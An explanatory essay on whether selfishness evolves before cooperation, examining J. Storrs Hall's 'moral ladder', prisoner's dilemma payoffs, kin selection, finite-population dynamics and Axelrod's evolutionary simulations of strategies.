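# The Evolution of Morality and the Claim That Selfishness Evolves Before Cooperation

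## What it means to say that selfishness evolved first

Biologists, economists, psychologists and philosophers who study the evolution of morality try to explain how natural selection could have produced creatures that help one another, keep to norms and blame those who break them. Selection favours traits that lead their bearers to leave more descendants, and helping others usually puts the helper at some disadvantage, so the existence of helpers needs explaining. In many of their accounts, selfish behaviour came first, cooperation grew out of it, and morality grew out of cooperation.

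In *Ethics for Machines*, a December 2006 lecture, J. Storrs Hall gave an unusually explicit version of the claim that selfishness evolves first. Hall, then at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in Palo Alto, described a "moral ladder" on which each successful strategy is slightly nicer than the population it enters. This is definite enough to test, but testing it or any similar claim requires care over what "selfish" and "first" mean. "Selfish" can describe genes, behaviour or motives. "First" can refer to the history of life, a run of a computer model or childhood, or it can mean only that theorists expect selfishness unless something else intervenes.

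### Genes, behaviour and motives

An organism's fitness is its expected number of offspring, and the fitness of a trait or strategy is its expected number of copies. Natural selection happens when inherited variants differ in fitness, so that the fitter variant makes up a growing share of each generation. Suppose one organism in a hundred carries a variant, and carriers leave 11 offspring for every 10 that non-carriers leave. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a tenth each generation, and after about fifty generations half the population carries the variant.

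The phrase "selfish gene", which the biologist Richard Dawkins made famous, describes how gene variants spread and does not imply that animals behave selfishly. William FitzPatrick, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism*, gives the example of honeybees. A worker that stings a mammal dies because her barbed sting tears out of her body, and she is sterile, so she leaves no offspring. Yet gene variants that dispose workers to sting can spread, because the colony is one family and the queen whom the worker defends goes on producing sisters who carry the same variants. Bees, ants and wasps also inherit genes in an unusual way that makes full sisters more closely related to each other than a mother is to her daughters. This may have helped sterility evolve, though biologists still debate the theory.

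In the gene sense, everything that selection spreads is selfish, including the bee's suicide. The claim that this kind of selfishness came first therefore cannot be wrong, but for the same reason it is no evidence of the order in which behaviours appeared.

In the behavioural sense, whether an act is selfish depends on who gains and who loses from it. The reference article *Altruism, Biological* sorts acts by their effects on fitness. Altruism lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, mutualism raises both, and selfishness benefits the actor while harming others or doing nothing for them. This definition of selfishness covers both a bacterium that digests its own food in isolation and one that releases no digestive enzymes and absorbs food broken down by its neighbours' enzymes. Only the second follows a selfish strategy in a narrower and more useful sense, which is a rule of behaviour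 under which an individual takes benefits from others and gives none. Biologists call such an individual a cheat.

Motives are another matter again. The philosopher Richard Kraut (2025) reserves "selfish", in its ordinary use, for behaviour that springs solely from a desire to benefit oneself. Bacteria have no desires, so in this sense they are neither selfish nor unselfish. People are, and their motives can diverge from both the effects of their acts and the evolutionary history behind them. A shopkeeper who gives honest change only to keep his customers is cooperating from a selfish motive. FitzPatrick's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy runs the other way: someone posts a cheque to UNICEF for children in Darfur. The giver may care about those children for their own sake, even if the disposition to care spread among human ancestors because they seldom had friendly dealings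 with outsiders, so that undiscriminating kindness mostly reached relatives or people who would repay it. (FitzPatrick allows that the cheque may instead come from values the giver has reached by moral reflection.)

Writers who mix these senses can disagree without noticing that they are discussing different things. In *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Doris, Stich and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the long dispute over whether people are ever truly altruistic to different uses of the word "altruism". Psychological egoism is the thesis that everyone ultimately cares only about their own good. It concerns only motives, so evidence about gene frequencies or bacterial enzymes cannot establish it.

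### Cooperation without morality

Cooperation, in the broad sense, is behaviour that benefits another. Ants in a colony cooperate a great deal by dividing labour between queen, workers and soldiers, sharing food and passing on information. They can do this without thinking that their nestmates ought to work harder or resenting the ones that don't.

*Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that the central thing to explain about morality is a capacity for normative guidance, which means being moved to act by judgments about how people ought to behave. Sympathy and helpfulness without such judgments amount only to "proto-morality". The entry also notes that many authors use "morality" more loosely, for any kindly feeling or behaviour, which makes it easy to claim to have explained the evolution of morality after explaining only the evolution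 of helping.

The familiar story of selfishness, then cooperation, then morality therefore has two steps, and evidence for the step from selfishness to cooperation is not evidence for the step from cooperation to morality. On one view, the capacity for moral judgment is an adaptation that selection favoured because it held groups together. On another, people make moral judgments because they are reflective animals with general intelligence, and selection never favoured moral judgment itself. Both views are compatible with selfishness and cooperation having evolved in either order.

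Hall has written about both norms and strategies. *Ethics for Machines* (Hall, 2000), an essay that shares its title with the later lecture, presents a theory of norms. It compares moral codes to the grammars of languages, in that humans inherit a readiness to learn a code, and the code makes them act against what looks like their own interest. The moral ladder of 2006 is about strategies in a game, which cooperate or fail to cooperate without holding any norms.

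### The prisoner's dilemma

The game in question is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. With the payoffs that most of the literature on evolving strategies uses, the scores are these:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
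| **First player cooperates** | 3 each | First 0, second 5 |
| **First player defects** | First 5, second 0 | 1 each |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more either way, so two players who each act in their own interest get 1 each, when they could have had 3. In this game, cooperating always leaves a player worse off than defecting would, but that isn't true of cooperation in general. Two animals that huddle for warmth both benefit immediately, so they face no dilemma.

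The game changes when the same two players meet repeatedly, because each can respond to the other's earlier moves. Steady mutual cooperation earns each player 3 a round, which is the best the pair can do together, since taking turns exploiting each other would average only 2.5. A strategy in the repeated game is a rule for choosing every move. ALLD, the standard formal model of a selfish strategy, always defects. Tit for tat, or TFT, cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move.

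Over ten rounds, two TFT players cooperate throughout and score 30 each, while two ALLD players score 10 each. When ALLD meets TFT, ALLD scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. TFT scores nothing in the first round and ends with 9. If strategies reproduce according to their scores, a lone TFT player among defectors dies out by a narrow margin, because it scores 9 against each of them and they score 10 against one another. A lone ALLD player among TFT players dies out by a wide margin, because it scores 14 where they score 30. With these numbers, a population of either kind keeps out a single newcomer of the other kind, so the payoffs don't determine which population came first.

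### Four meanings of "first"

The most literal reading is historical: creatures that did not cooperate lived before creatures that did. Whether this is true depends on the level of organization. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, observes that genomes, cells, multicellular organisms, insect colonies and human societies all rest on cooperation. A solitary wasp lives alone, but its body consists of millions of cells that work together, and each cell depends on genes that replicate together. So a solitary stage before the first insect colonies would still come late in the history of cooperation. Once the level is stated, biologists can test the claim by reconstructing from living relatives whether a cooperative species had solitary ancestors, or by watching cooperation arise in the laboratory among molecules or microbes that began without it.

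The historical reading also depends on which of the two bacteria counts as selfish. If "selfish" includes the one that feeds alone, a selfish stage almost certainly preceded cooperation, but that claim is not very informative. If "selfish" means the cheat, the historical reading is doubtful from the start, because a cheat needs cooperators to live off. Evidence that particular cheats descend from cooperators, or could not have survived before cooperators existed, would count directly against that reading.

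"First" can also refer to the order of events in a model run. The modeller fills a population with strategies, lets the better scorers multiply, and records which strategies become common and when. If the run begins with nothing but ALLD, selfishness comes first because the modeller put it there. That selfishness comes first is a finding only if populations that begin with a random mixture of strategies, or with cooperators, pass through a phase of defection before cooperation takes hold, and still do so when the payoffs and the length of the game change. Runs in which cooperation spreads from the start would count against it, as would runs in which cooperation spreads and then collapses, because the order is reversed. Even a robust result would be about the model. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, FitzPatrick cautions that showing how altruism could evolve is a long way from showing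 that it did evolve that way. He also reports the philosopher Philip Kitcher's doubt that human ancestors ever played enough repeated two-person dilemmas for the best-known models to apply.

On the developmental reading, selfishness comes first in each child's life. Hall holds this too. In the 2006 lecture he recalled the moral basis of childhood as something like "mine, mine, mine", and a year later he wrote in *The Age of Virtuous Machines* that babies are "born to lie, cheat, and steal". He reasoned that genes can't be matched in advance to the society a child will meet, so children are born prepared for the nastiest kind, and those who turn out to live among civilised people can grow out of it. Psychologists can check the premise by studying what infants do before they have had much training. If infants help others without reward as early as they grab things, that would count against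 it. Even if Hall is right about babies, he explains their selfishness as protection in case the adults around them don't cooperate, which doesn't imply that a baby's development repeats the evolution of the species.

The developmental reading can be true of a behaviour even when the historical reading is false, as with feeding in honeybees. A larva eats what the workers bring and does no work, and if she becomes a worker she then labours for the colony until she dies, so she takes before she gives. But a larva that depends on others for every meal can survive only where adults already bring food, so this dependence cannot have evolved before the adults' giving.

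Some authors mean that selfishness is the default, not that it came earlier in time. They treat it as the outcome to expect when no special mechanism is at work, and cooperation as the thing that needs explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives an argument for this that is close to a matter of definition: altruism puts the altruist at a disadvantage, so it cannot evolve if selection acts only between individuals. Nowak takes the same starting point when he describes cooperation as selfish replicators giving up some of their reproductive potential to help one another.

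Fossils cannot settle whether selfishness is the default. That depends on whether cooperation that involves sacrifice always requires some further condition, such as kinship or repeated meetings, while selfishness requires none. The prisoner's dilemma supports the default for a single encounter. Mutualism limits it, because helping that immediately benefits the helper needs no further explanation. Cheating limits it further, because cheats need cooperators to exploit. The default also does not make the evolution of cooperation surprising. FitzPatrick finds nothing paradoxical in the evolution even of unselfish motives, which spread whenever they help propagate the genes behind them better than the alternatives do.

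### Hall's moral ladder

Hall drew his ladder from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's simulations, in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma and the better scorers left more copies. Hall says that in many cases the program that emerges from a population is just "slightly nicer" than that population. He adds that the nicer strategies that come later in the series would "get eaten alive" if someone put them back among the earlier populations. His purpose was practical, since he wanted people to build consciences into machines rather than wait for many machine societies to fail while consciences evolved.

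The claim about small steps and the claim about putting strategies back are independent, and the argument depends mostly on the second. A population might move from defection to cooperation by small steps even if the nicest strategy could have succeeded at the start, had it happened to appear. The selfish stage would then be an accident of where the population began. The order is in any sense necessary only if later strategies fail in earlier populations.

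The ten-round scores give the claim about failure some support, but more for unconditional cooperation than for TFT. A strategy that always cooperates scores 0 against ALLD and hands it 50, so "eaten alive" seems a fair description. TFT fails if it arrives alone, but it is hardly eaten alive, since it scores 9 where the defectors score 10 among themselves. TFT also doesn't fit the idea of small steps, because it is far more than "slightly" nicer than a population of defectors when it plays another TFT. Hall does not define "nicer", and the obvious measure, the share of moves on which a strategy cooperates, depends on the opponent. TFT cooperates on one move in ten against ALLD and on all ten against another TFT. Anyone testing the claim has to settle on a measure before ranking strategies by niceness.

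Hall explains the climb by saying that a small group of nicer strategies arises, its members find each other, and they do better together than the cheats around them. Biologists call it assortment when cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. But if a group of slightly nicer strategies can get established that way, it is not obvious why a group of much nicer ones could not do the same in the same early population. Hall may be assuming that the nicer a strategy is, the less it defends itself against the cheats it still meets. That is plausible for a strategy that always cooperates, but much less so for TFT.

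Both claims can be tested fairly directly. To test the claim about small steps, researchers could record every strategy that spreads through a population and compare how often it cooperates with how often the residents did just before it arrived. Hall says only "in many cases", so a single exception would not refute him, but frequent large jumps or frequent successes by less cooperative newcomers would. To test the claim about failure, researchers could put strategies from late in a run into populations from early in it, first one at a time and then in groups. Programmers can do this by saving copies during the run, and microbiologists can do much the same with bacteria by freezing ancestors and thawing them later to compete against their descendants.

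## Mathematical models of how cooperation enters a selfish population

Hall's ladder starts from a population of defectors, so a nicer strategy needs some way to become established there. In the ten-round game, a lone TFT player scores one point less than the defectors around it. Theorists have found several ways to make up this deficit, and have also described games in which the nicer strategy has no deficit to begin with.

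### Why a lone cooperator fails

Most models replace the ten fixed rounds with a constant chance, here 0.9, that another round will follow, because players who know which round is last have a reason to defect in it. A strategy that imitates TFT for nine rounds and then defects scores 32 against TFT, while TFT scores 30 against itself. Once everyone defects in the tenth round, the same reasoning applies to the ninth, and so on back to the first, but only if players know when the game will end.

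The first round always takes place, the second with probability 0.9, the third with probability 0.81, and so on. The sum is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 expected rounds, so the expected totals match those of the ten-round game:

| Score of | against TFT | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 30 | 9 |
| **ALLD** | 14 | 10 |

No strategy, including TFT, can outscore ALLD when only one player in a population of ALLD players uses it. Against ALLD, a player can get at most 1 per round, and only by defecting. Cooperating loses a point and has no effect on what ALLD does next. So no strategy can total more than 10 against ALLD, and a lone newcomer meets only ALLD players. The argument works for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs and any chance of another round.

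Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can displace it once it is common. ALLD is stable against TFT, because it scores 10 against itself and TFT scores only 9 against it. But ALLD has no advantage over a variant of TFT that defects first and then copies the other player's previous move. Among defectors, this variant has no cooperative moves to copy, so it always defects and also scores 10. Selection neither favours nor opposes it, and its numbers can rise by chance.

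### How a small cluster gets in

Suppose that a few TFT players arrive together and that a fraction p of their meetings are with each other. They are too few to noticeably change the defectors' average of 10. A TFT player averages 30p + 9(1 − p), or 9 + 21p, which exceeds 10 once p is greater than 1/21, a little under 5 per cent. The threshold is low because TFT scores only one point below the defectors' average when it meets a defector, but twenty points above it when it meets another TFT player. It therefore does as well as the defectors even if it meets twenty of them for every TFT player.

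The threshold depends on how long the players expect to go on meeting. If w is the chance of another round, the same algebra gives a threshold of (1 − w)/(3 − w) for these payoffs. At w = 0.5, members of the cluster need to have 20% of their meetings with each other, and at w = 0.99 they need about 0.5%. At w = 0, the players meet only once, so TFT simply cooperates, and the threshold is a third.

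A strategy that always cooperates can invade a population of ALLD only if p, the share of its interactions that are with its own kind, is above a third, however long the game lasts. With a 0.9 chance of another round, it scores 30 against its own kind and 0 against ALLD, while ALLD players score 10 against each other, so 30p must exceed 10. TFT needs only a seventh as much clustering under the same conditions, so Hall's "eaten alive" still fits unconditional cooperators better than TFT when newcomers arrive in groups.

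Suppose instead that there is no clustering, so everyone in a large population meets at random, and that TFT players make up a share q of it. TFT players still average 30q + 9(1 − q), or 9 + 21q. Defectors now meet TFT players as often as anyone else does, and they score 14 against them rather than the 10 they score against each other, so their average rises to 10 + 4q. TFT does better when q exceeds 1/17 (just under 6 per cent).

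One reason the two thresholds differ is that under random mixing the defectors also benefit from TFT's presence, while a negligible cluster leaves their average unchanged. More importantly, 1/21 is the share of the newcomers' meetings that must be with each other, while 1/17 is the share of the whole population that must play TFT. In a population of a million, fifty TFT players who live near each other could satisfy the clustering condition. With random mixing, TFT would need nearly 59,000 players before it began to spread.

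A single formula covers both cases. Suppose every player has a fraction r of its meetings with its own type and the rest at random, and let x be TFT's share of the population. TFT earns 20 more than ALLD in meetings with its own type and 17x − 1 more in random meetings, which is negative while x is small. TFT's overall advantage is 20r + (1 − r)(17x − 1). This is positive when r exceeds 1/21 if x is zero, and when x exceeds 1/17 if r is zero. The formula also suggests a plausible history in which a TFT cluster first grows because its members meet each other, and eventually becomes common enough to do better than ALLD even in random meetings.

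The same process does not work in reverse. A cluster of defectors in a TFT population averages 10p + 14(1 − p), at most 14, while the residents earn 30. Clustering hurts the defectors because they do worse with each other than with TFT. In general, two players with the same strategy cannot average more than 3 a round, and residents who never defect first already get 3.

TFT must still resist a lone newcomer, which it can do only if the game lasts long enough. With these payoffs, ALLD beats TFT if w is below 1/2, and a strategy that alternates defection and cooperation beats it if w is below 2/3. At w = 0.9, the alternating strategy scores about 26.3 against TFT, below the 30 that TFT scores against itself.

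### Kinship and Hamilton's rule

In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton published a condition under which helping can spread among relatives. It can be derived from the donation game, a simplified prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator gives up a payoff c to give its partner a larger payoff b, and a defector does nothing. The players meet only once, so they cannot reciprocate.

A fraction r of each player's meetings are with its own type, and the rest are with random members of a population in which cooperators have share x. A cooperator loses c in every meeting and receives b whenever its partner is also a cooperator, so it averages rb + (1 − r)xb − c. A defector receives b only when a random partner is a cooperator, so it averages (1 − r)xb. Subtracting the defector's average from the cooperator's leaves rb − c.

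The share x has dropped out, so if rb is greater than c, cooperators do better than defectors however rare they are, and there is no threshold to cross. If rb is less than c, they do worse at every frequency. For full siblings, the standard example, r is 1/2, because someone with a rare gene variant has about an even chance of sharing it with a brother or sister. Helping siblings then spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Such a variant can start to increase as soon as its first carrier has children. A stage without helping could still have come earlier, but only because no such variant had yet arisen.

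Although the rule is associated with families, its algebra requires only that players tend to meet others of their own type. *Evolution of Cooperation*, a paper that puts kin selection and reciprocity into the same kind of payoff matrix, treats r as the likelihood of such meetings and relatedness as one source of them among others. When r is above c/b, defection is no longer stable. For reciprocity, the paper instead uses the chance that a player already knows its partner's strategy. If that chance is above c/b, a population of TFT players is stable, but so is a population of defectors, so a lone reciprocator cannot invade it.

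Kinship and reciprocity can also work together. The TFT cluster needed only 1/21 of its members' meetings to be with each other, and first cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so TFT players who mostly met their first cousins would satisfy the condition. Second cousins, at 1/32, would not be close enough.

The cancellation of x is special to the donation game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in a single encounter, a cooperator's advantage under assortment is 3r − 1 − (1 − r)x, which shrinks as cooperators become common. They can invade once r passes 1/3, but they replace the defectors completely only if r is at least 1/2. At r = 0.4 they spread only until they are a third of the population. So even in a very simple model, kinship may leave a permanent mixture of cooperators and defectors.

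### Finite populations and the one-third rule

The thresholds so far assume a population so large that luck averages out. In a real population, a strategy at a small disadvantage sometimes spreads by chance, and if it becomes common enough to have an advantage, selection then favors it. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) shows when this happens often enough to matter.

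Nowak and colleagues modelled a population with a constant number of individuals, N. At each step one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces an individual chosen at random. Eventually the descendants of a single newcomer either die out or take over. If the newcomer's strategy made no difference to fitness, its descendants would take over with probability 1/N, the same as anyone else's. Nowak and colleagues therefore say that selection favours tit-for-tat (TFT) replacing unconditional defection (ALLD) if the descendants of a single TFT player take over with a probability above 1/N.

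Their result applies to pairs of strategies that each do best against themselves, as TFT and ALLD do here. When selection is weak (the game contributes only a little to fitness) and the population is reasonably large, selection favours the newcomer if its threshold under random mixing is below one third. TFT's threshold is 1/17, well below that. Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007) state the rule equivalently in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, where the newcomer must be fitter than the resident when it makes up a third of the population. At that frequency, TFT's average payoff is 16 and ALLD's is about 11.3.

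The fraction one third comes from how a single newcomer's lineage grows. To take over, the lineage must pass through every size from 1 to N, and most such lineages stay small and die out. When selection is weak, the formula for the takeover probability weights the newcomer's advantage at size i in proportion to N − i, so small sizes count most. The average share under these weights is one third. Because TFT's advantage rises linearly with its share, its weighted average advantage equals its advantage at a share of one third. With ten expected rounds, TFT's losses while it is very rare are too small to outweigh its later gains.

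With the same payoffs, Nowak and colleagues find that more than three rounds on average are enough in a large population. For ten rounds, their formula gives a minimum population of four. In a population of two or three, helping a partner means helping a large part of the competition. They also propose a stricter definition of evolutionary stability for finite populations, under which selection must oppose both a newcomer's initial spread and its eventual takeover. With ten rounds and weak selection, their conditions give almost the opposite of what the infinite model suggests. ALLD is stable against TFT only when N is two or three, while TFT is stable against ALLD in every population of three or more.

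"Favoured" does not mean likely, however. In a related calculation in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, a single TFT player among 99 defectors takes over with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a neutral newcomer. It still fails almost 99 times in 100. On average the population would need about 77 such arrivals before one succeeded, where a neutral strategy would need 100. (Success need not be lasting either, since unconditional cooperators can then replace TFT and let defectors back in.)

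The rule stops holding if the population grows very large while selection stays at a fixed strength. Selection against TFT while it is rare then becomes too strong, and TFT falls below the neutral benchmark again. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* notes that the derivation must assume weak selection before it assumes a large population, and suggests that no similar rule may hold when population size fluctuates. The calculations for games with several players in *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* also depend on how weak selection is relative to population size. *Public goods games on any population structure* points out that when individuals meet only their neighbours on an irregular network, the first cooperator's chances also depend on where it appears.

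Still, the one-third rule weakens the case that a population of defectors is trapped. A small or medium-sized population could escape defection without kinship or clustering, given repeated meetings and enough time.

### Reciprocators first, unconditional altruists second

David Chavalarias, a complex-systems researcher in Paris, describes a two-stage route to cooperation. His model in *Emergence of cooperation, selection of interactions and network formation*, which builds on one he presented in *Modeling Endogenous Social Networks*, begins with selfish agents and lets them choose partners. One kind of cooperator prepares the way for a nicer one, which makes the model closer than most to Hall's ladder.

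The agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which one moves first and the other sees that move before answering. Each agent makes one proposal per period but may answer any number. If the partner cooperates, the proposer adds that partner to an address book. In later periods, the proposer picks someone from the book with a fixed probability, which Chavalarias varies, and otherwise meets a random member of the population.

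The model has three types of agent. Altruists always cooperate. Selfish agents always defect when responding to a proposer, and they return to any altruist they know to defect again. Reciprocators copy the proposer's move when responding, and they cooperate with partners in their address books. When making the first move with a stranger, both selfish agents and reciprocators defect as long as reciprocators are too rare to make cooperation worthwhile.

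Chavalarias proves that a few altruists cannot invade a large, entirely selfish population. Reciprocators can enter it, but only by chance. Without altruists, nobody cooperates first, so reciprocators have no cooperation to return and behave exactly as selfish agents do. They therefore get the same payoff, and their share of the population drifts randomly. The same happens to the tit-for-tat variant that opens with defection when it is among players who always defect.

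Once there are enough reciprocators, altruists can spread. An altruist who approaches a reciprocator gets cooperation in return. A reciprocator that defects against an altruist still receives cooperation, so it records the altruist in its address book and returns later to cooperate. Altruists therefore have many more meetings than anyone else. In one simulation of 1,000 agents, who used their address books only 30 per cent of the time, Chavalarias started with 80 per cent selfish agents, 19 per cent reciprocators and 1 per cent altruists. The population moved to a mixture of all three types and circled around it for the rest of the run, which lasted 250 average lifetimes.

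That simulation began with the reciprocators already in place, so it tested only the second stage. Chavalarias describes the drift as very slow, but reciprocators may not need to spread far by drift. With the simulation's settings, his payoff formulas imply that the first altruists do better than selfish agents once reciprocators make up a little under 2 per cent of the population. A neutral type that starts as one agent in a thousand has roughly a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 2 per cent.

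The model's payoffs are a more serious worry. An altruist scores 0 when a selfish agent exploits it, and an agent's fitness is the sum of its scores over all its meetings. Extra visits from exploiters therefore never make an altruist worse off, and visits from reciprocators make it better off. If helping lowered the altruist's score at each meeting, as in the donation game, attracting many visitors could ruin it. Chavalarias does not explore this, though he lists other simplifications, such as assuming that agents know how common each type is and never make mistakes.

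Taken at face value, the model supports part of Hall's account, because unconditional altruists fail among the selfish and succeed later, after another strategy has changed the population. It gives less support to the idea that cooperation evolves in small steps. Until the first altruist appears, the reciprocators that make its success possible behave no more nicely than the agents they replace, and that altruist is much nicer than everyone around it.

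### Games in which helping needs no selfish stage

All of these routes start from a game in which a cooperator would do better to defect in a single encounter. Nowak writes that natural selection opposes cooperation unless a specific mechanism is at work. He is referring to helping that involves a sacrifice, and much helping may involve none.

In by-product mutualism, an individual benefits others by doing what is already best for itself. A bird that flies up when it sees a hawk saves its own life, and its flight warns the rest of the flock. Suppose a helper loses 1 unit of payoff by helping, gains 2, and gives its partner 3. Among individuals who never help, a lone helper gains 1 from each meeting, while the others get 0 from one another. Among helpers, each gets 4, and one who stopped helping would get 3. Helping is better by 1 whatever the partner does, so in a large population it spreads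 from the first helper onwards, and a population that starts with all helpers stays that way.

In an intermediate case, the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and either can dig. A clear road is worth 4 to each driver, and digging takes 2 units of work, which they share if both dig. Two diggers therefore get 3 each, a lone digger gets 2 while the idle partner gets 4, and both get 0 if neither digs. Each behaviour can invade a population of the other, because a digger among idlers gets 2 rather than 0 and an idler among diggers gets 4 rather than 3. From any mixed start, a randomly mixing population settles at two thirds diggers. Selfishness therefore does not come before cooperation here in any general sense.

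The stag hunt is a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching what the other does. Two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each. One who tries it alone gets 0, and anyone can catch a hare alone for 1. If a share x of the population hunts stag, stag hunting averages 4x and hare hunting averages 1, so stag hunting does better when more than a quarter of the population does it. A lone stag hunter does worse than the rest of the population, as a lone tit-for-tat (TFT) player does, but neither hunter has a reason to leave a successful stag hunt. If a hare is worth 2, the threshold rises to a half. By the one-third rule, selection in a finite population would then no longer favour the lineage of a single stag hunter.

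Hare hunters take nothing from anyone, so they are not selfish in the way cheats are. If hare hunting came before stag hunting, cooperation would have followed solitary life with no stage of exploitation in between.

When TFT and ALLD are the only strategies, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as a stag hunt. TFT earns more than ALLD against TFT (30 to 14), but slightly less against ALLD (9 to 10). Defection is always the better choice in a single round, but with repetition the outcome depends on what the population was already doing. The one difference from the stag hunt is that ALLD earns more against a cooperator than against another defector.

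### How the starting population decides the order

Chavalarias argues that a model of how cooperation emerged should not assume that cooperation already exists, and he criticises earlier models that began with at least half the population cooperating. His rule is sensible for testing whether cooperation could arise from nothing, but selfishness then comes first only because the modeller chose it as the starting condition.

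If the repeated game begins with equal numbers of TFT and ALLD players who meet at random, TFT averages 19.5 and ALLD averages 12. Cooperation therefore spreads from the first generation, with no selfish phase. The same happens whenever TFT's starting share is above 1/17. Defection takes hold only if almost all players start as defectors, and cooperation can then spread only through clustering or luck.

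In a prisoner's dilemma with single encounters and random mixing, defectors increase from any mixed starting point and nothing in the model replaces them. The assumptions that make selfishness most certain therefore also rule out the cooperation that is supposed to follow. To produce selfishness first and cooperation second, a modeller has to start near universal defection and include something that lets cooperators spread, such as clustering or a population small enough for chance to matter. Where kinship satisfies Hamilton's rule, or helping brings the helper an immediate net benefit, cooperators increase from the start.

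The choice of strategies also affects the result. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* treats this choice as a modelling assumption and calls for strategies that do not bias the outcome. Adding unconditional cooperators to the mixture of TFT and ALLD changes the order of events. If each strategy starts with a third of the population, ALLD averages 24.7, TFT 23 and the unconditional cooperators 20, since ALLD scores 50 against each unconditional cooperator. If each strategy then reproduces in proportion to its score, defectors grow from 33 per cent to about 41 per cent of the population in four generations. They then decline, because unconditional cooperators have become scarcer and TFT now scores best. This population passes through a selfish phase that the modeller did not build in, but the defectors' early growth depends on cooperators who were present from the start.

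## Computer simulations of evolving strategies

The theorists in the previous section chose two or three strategies and worked out which would spread. A computer simulation can instead start with randomly generated strategies, and mutation can then produce new ones that nobody had thought of.

### Axelrod's evolving populations

Axelrod, whose work Hall drew on, had held two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Academics and hobbyists submitted the strategies, and TFT won both times. In *Evolving New Strategies*, Axelrod (1987) then generated strategies by computer using a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates mating, mutation and selection.

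Each strategy was a string of 70 genes, and each gene was either C, for cooperate, or D, for defect. One round can end in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories of the last three rounds. Sixty-four of the genes set the strategy's next move, one for each history. The other six genes described three imaginary rounds, so that the strategy had something to respond to when play began. There are about 10²¹ such strings, far too many to check one by one.

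Each population had 20 strategies, and each game lasted 151 moves. A strategy with an average score mated once, one that scored a standard deviation above average mated twice, and one that scored a standard deviation below did not mate. Offspring combined stretches of their parents' strings, with about one mutation for every two offspring.

In ten of the runs, the strategies began as random strings and each played the 19 others, so each strategy's environment was the rest of the population. Cooperation and average scores fell at first. After about ten to twenty generations, both began to rise because some strategies had begun to reciprocate cooperation. These strategies did very well with each other and lost little to defectors, so they spread.

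Axelrod explains the early decline by the lack of responsive players. Against a partner who ignores your moves, defecting is always better. If that partner cooperates half the time, a defector averages 3 points a round and a cooperator 1.5. Defectors therefore multiply until they mostly meet each other and earn 1 point a round. By then, a strategy that can tell reciprocators from defectors has an advantage.

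This is the kind of evidence that the claim about selfishness needs, because the starting population was not selfish. Random strings cooperate on about half their moves, and selection then produced a phase of defection followed by one of cooperation. But the defectors had cooperators to exploit from the first generation. The full sequence was a mixture with a lot of indiscriminate cooperation, then widespread defection, then reciprocity.

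Evan Hourigan and David Eck found a similar dip in cooperation using a different kind of strategy. In *The Genetic Algorithm, the Evolution of Cooperation, and "Niceness" in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, based on Hourigan's 2004 honours thesis, each strategy is a small machine with 20 internal states. Each population started with 100 random machines, and every machine played 100 rounds against every other in each generation. Averaged over 100 runs, the number of mutually cooperative rounds fell during the first 50 generations, then rose to about 450,000 per generation, out of a possible 495,000. Hourigan and Eck suggest much the same explanation as Axelrod, though they did not test it separately.

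### Opponents that cannot change

Axelrod also ran the genetic algorithm 40 times against eight strategies from his second tournament, which stayed the same however badly they scored. He chose these eight because a strategy's scores against them predicted its score against all the entries.

Most populations evolved strategies that closely resembled TFT and made the same choice 95 per cent of the time. In 11 of the 40 runs, however, the typical strategy did substantially better than TFT by defecting on the first move, and sometimes the second, and using the response to identify the opponent. It could then exploit one of the eight opponents and establish mutual cooperation with most of the others. None of the human contestants had submitted a strategy that could do this.

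These successful strategies were less nice than TFT, which never defects first. But they depended on exploiting a strategy that could not die out. Axelrod points out that in a changing population the exploited strategy would become rarer, and its exploiters would lose their advantage.

Early evolution in the runs can also limit what comes later. A population that had settled on reciprocity seldom went on to evolve the more profitable strategy, because an opening defection lowers the score of a strategy that can't yet use the information it gains. Axelrod describes such populations as trapped at a local maximum, where every small change makes things worse even though a larger change could lead to a better strategy. The same could be true of the moral ladder. If a population's next step depends on its earlier ones, strategies may evolve in a different order from one run to another.

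### Forgiveness after mistakes

Axelrod's players never made mistakes. When one of two TFT players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they keep retaliating in turn until another accident interrupts them. *Forgiveness Math*, an article in *Discover* magazine based on interviews with Nowak and the Viennese mathematician Karl Sigmund, reports that a few mistakes lower TFT's average score against itself by 25 per cent. The score falls from 3 points a round to 2.25, which is what two players would average if they chose their moves by tossing coins.

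Generous TFT avoids this by forgiving some defections. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and it also cooperates after a random one in three defections. If it forgave more often, the other player could score more by defecting occasionally. In a long game, a player who defects once against Generous TFT gains 2 points in that round. If the player then goes back to cooperating, it loses 3 points in the next round whenever Generous TFT retaliates, which happens two times in three, so the expected loss is also 2 points.

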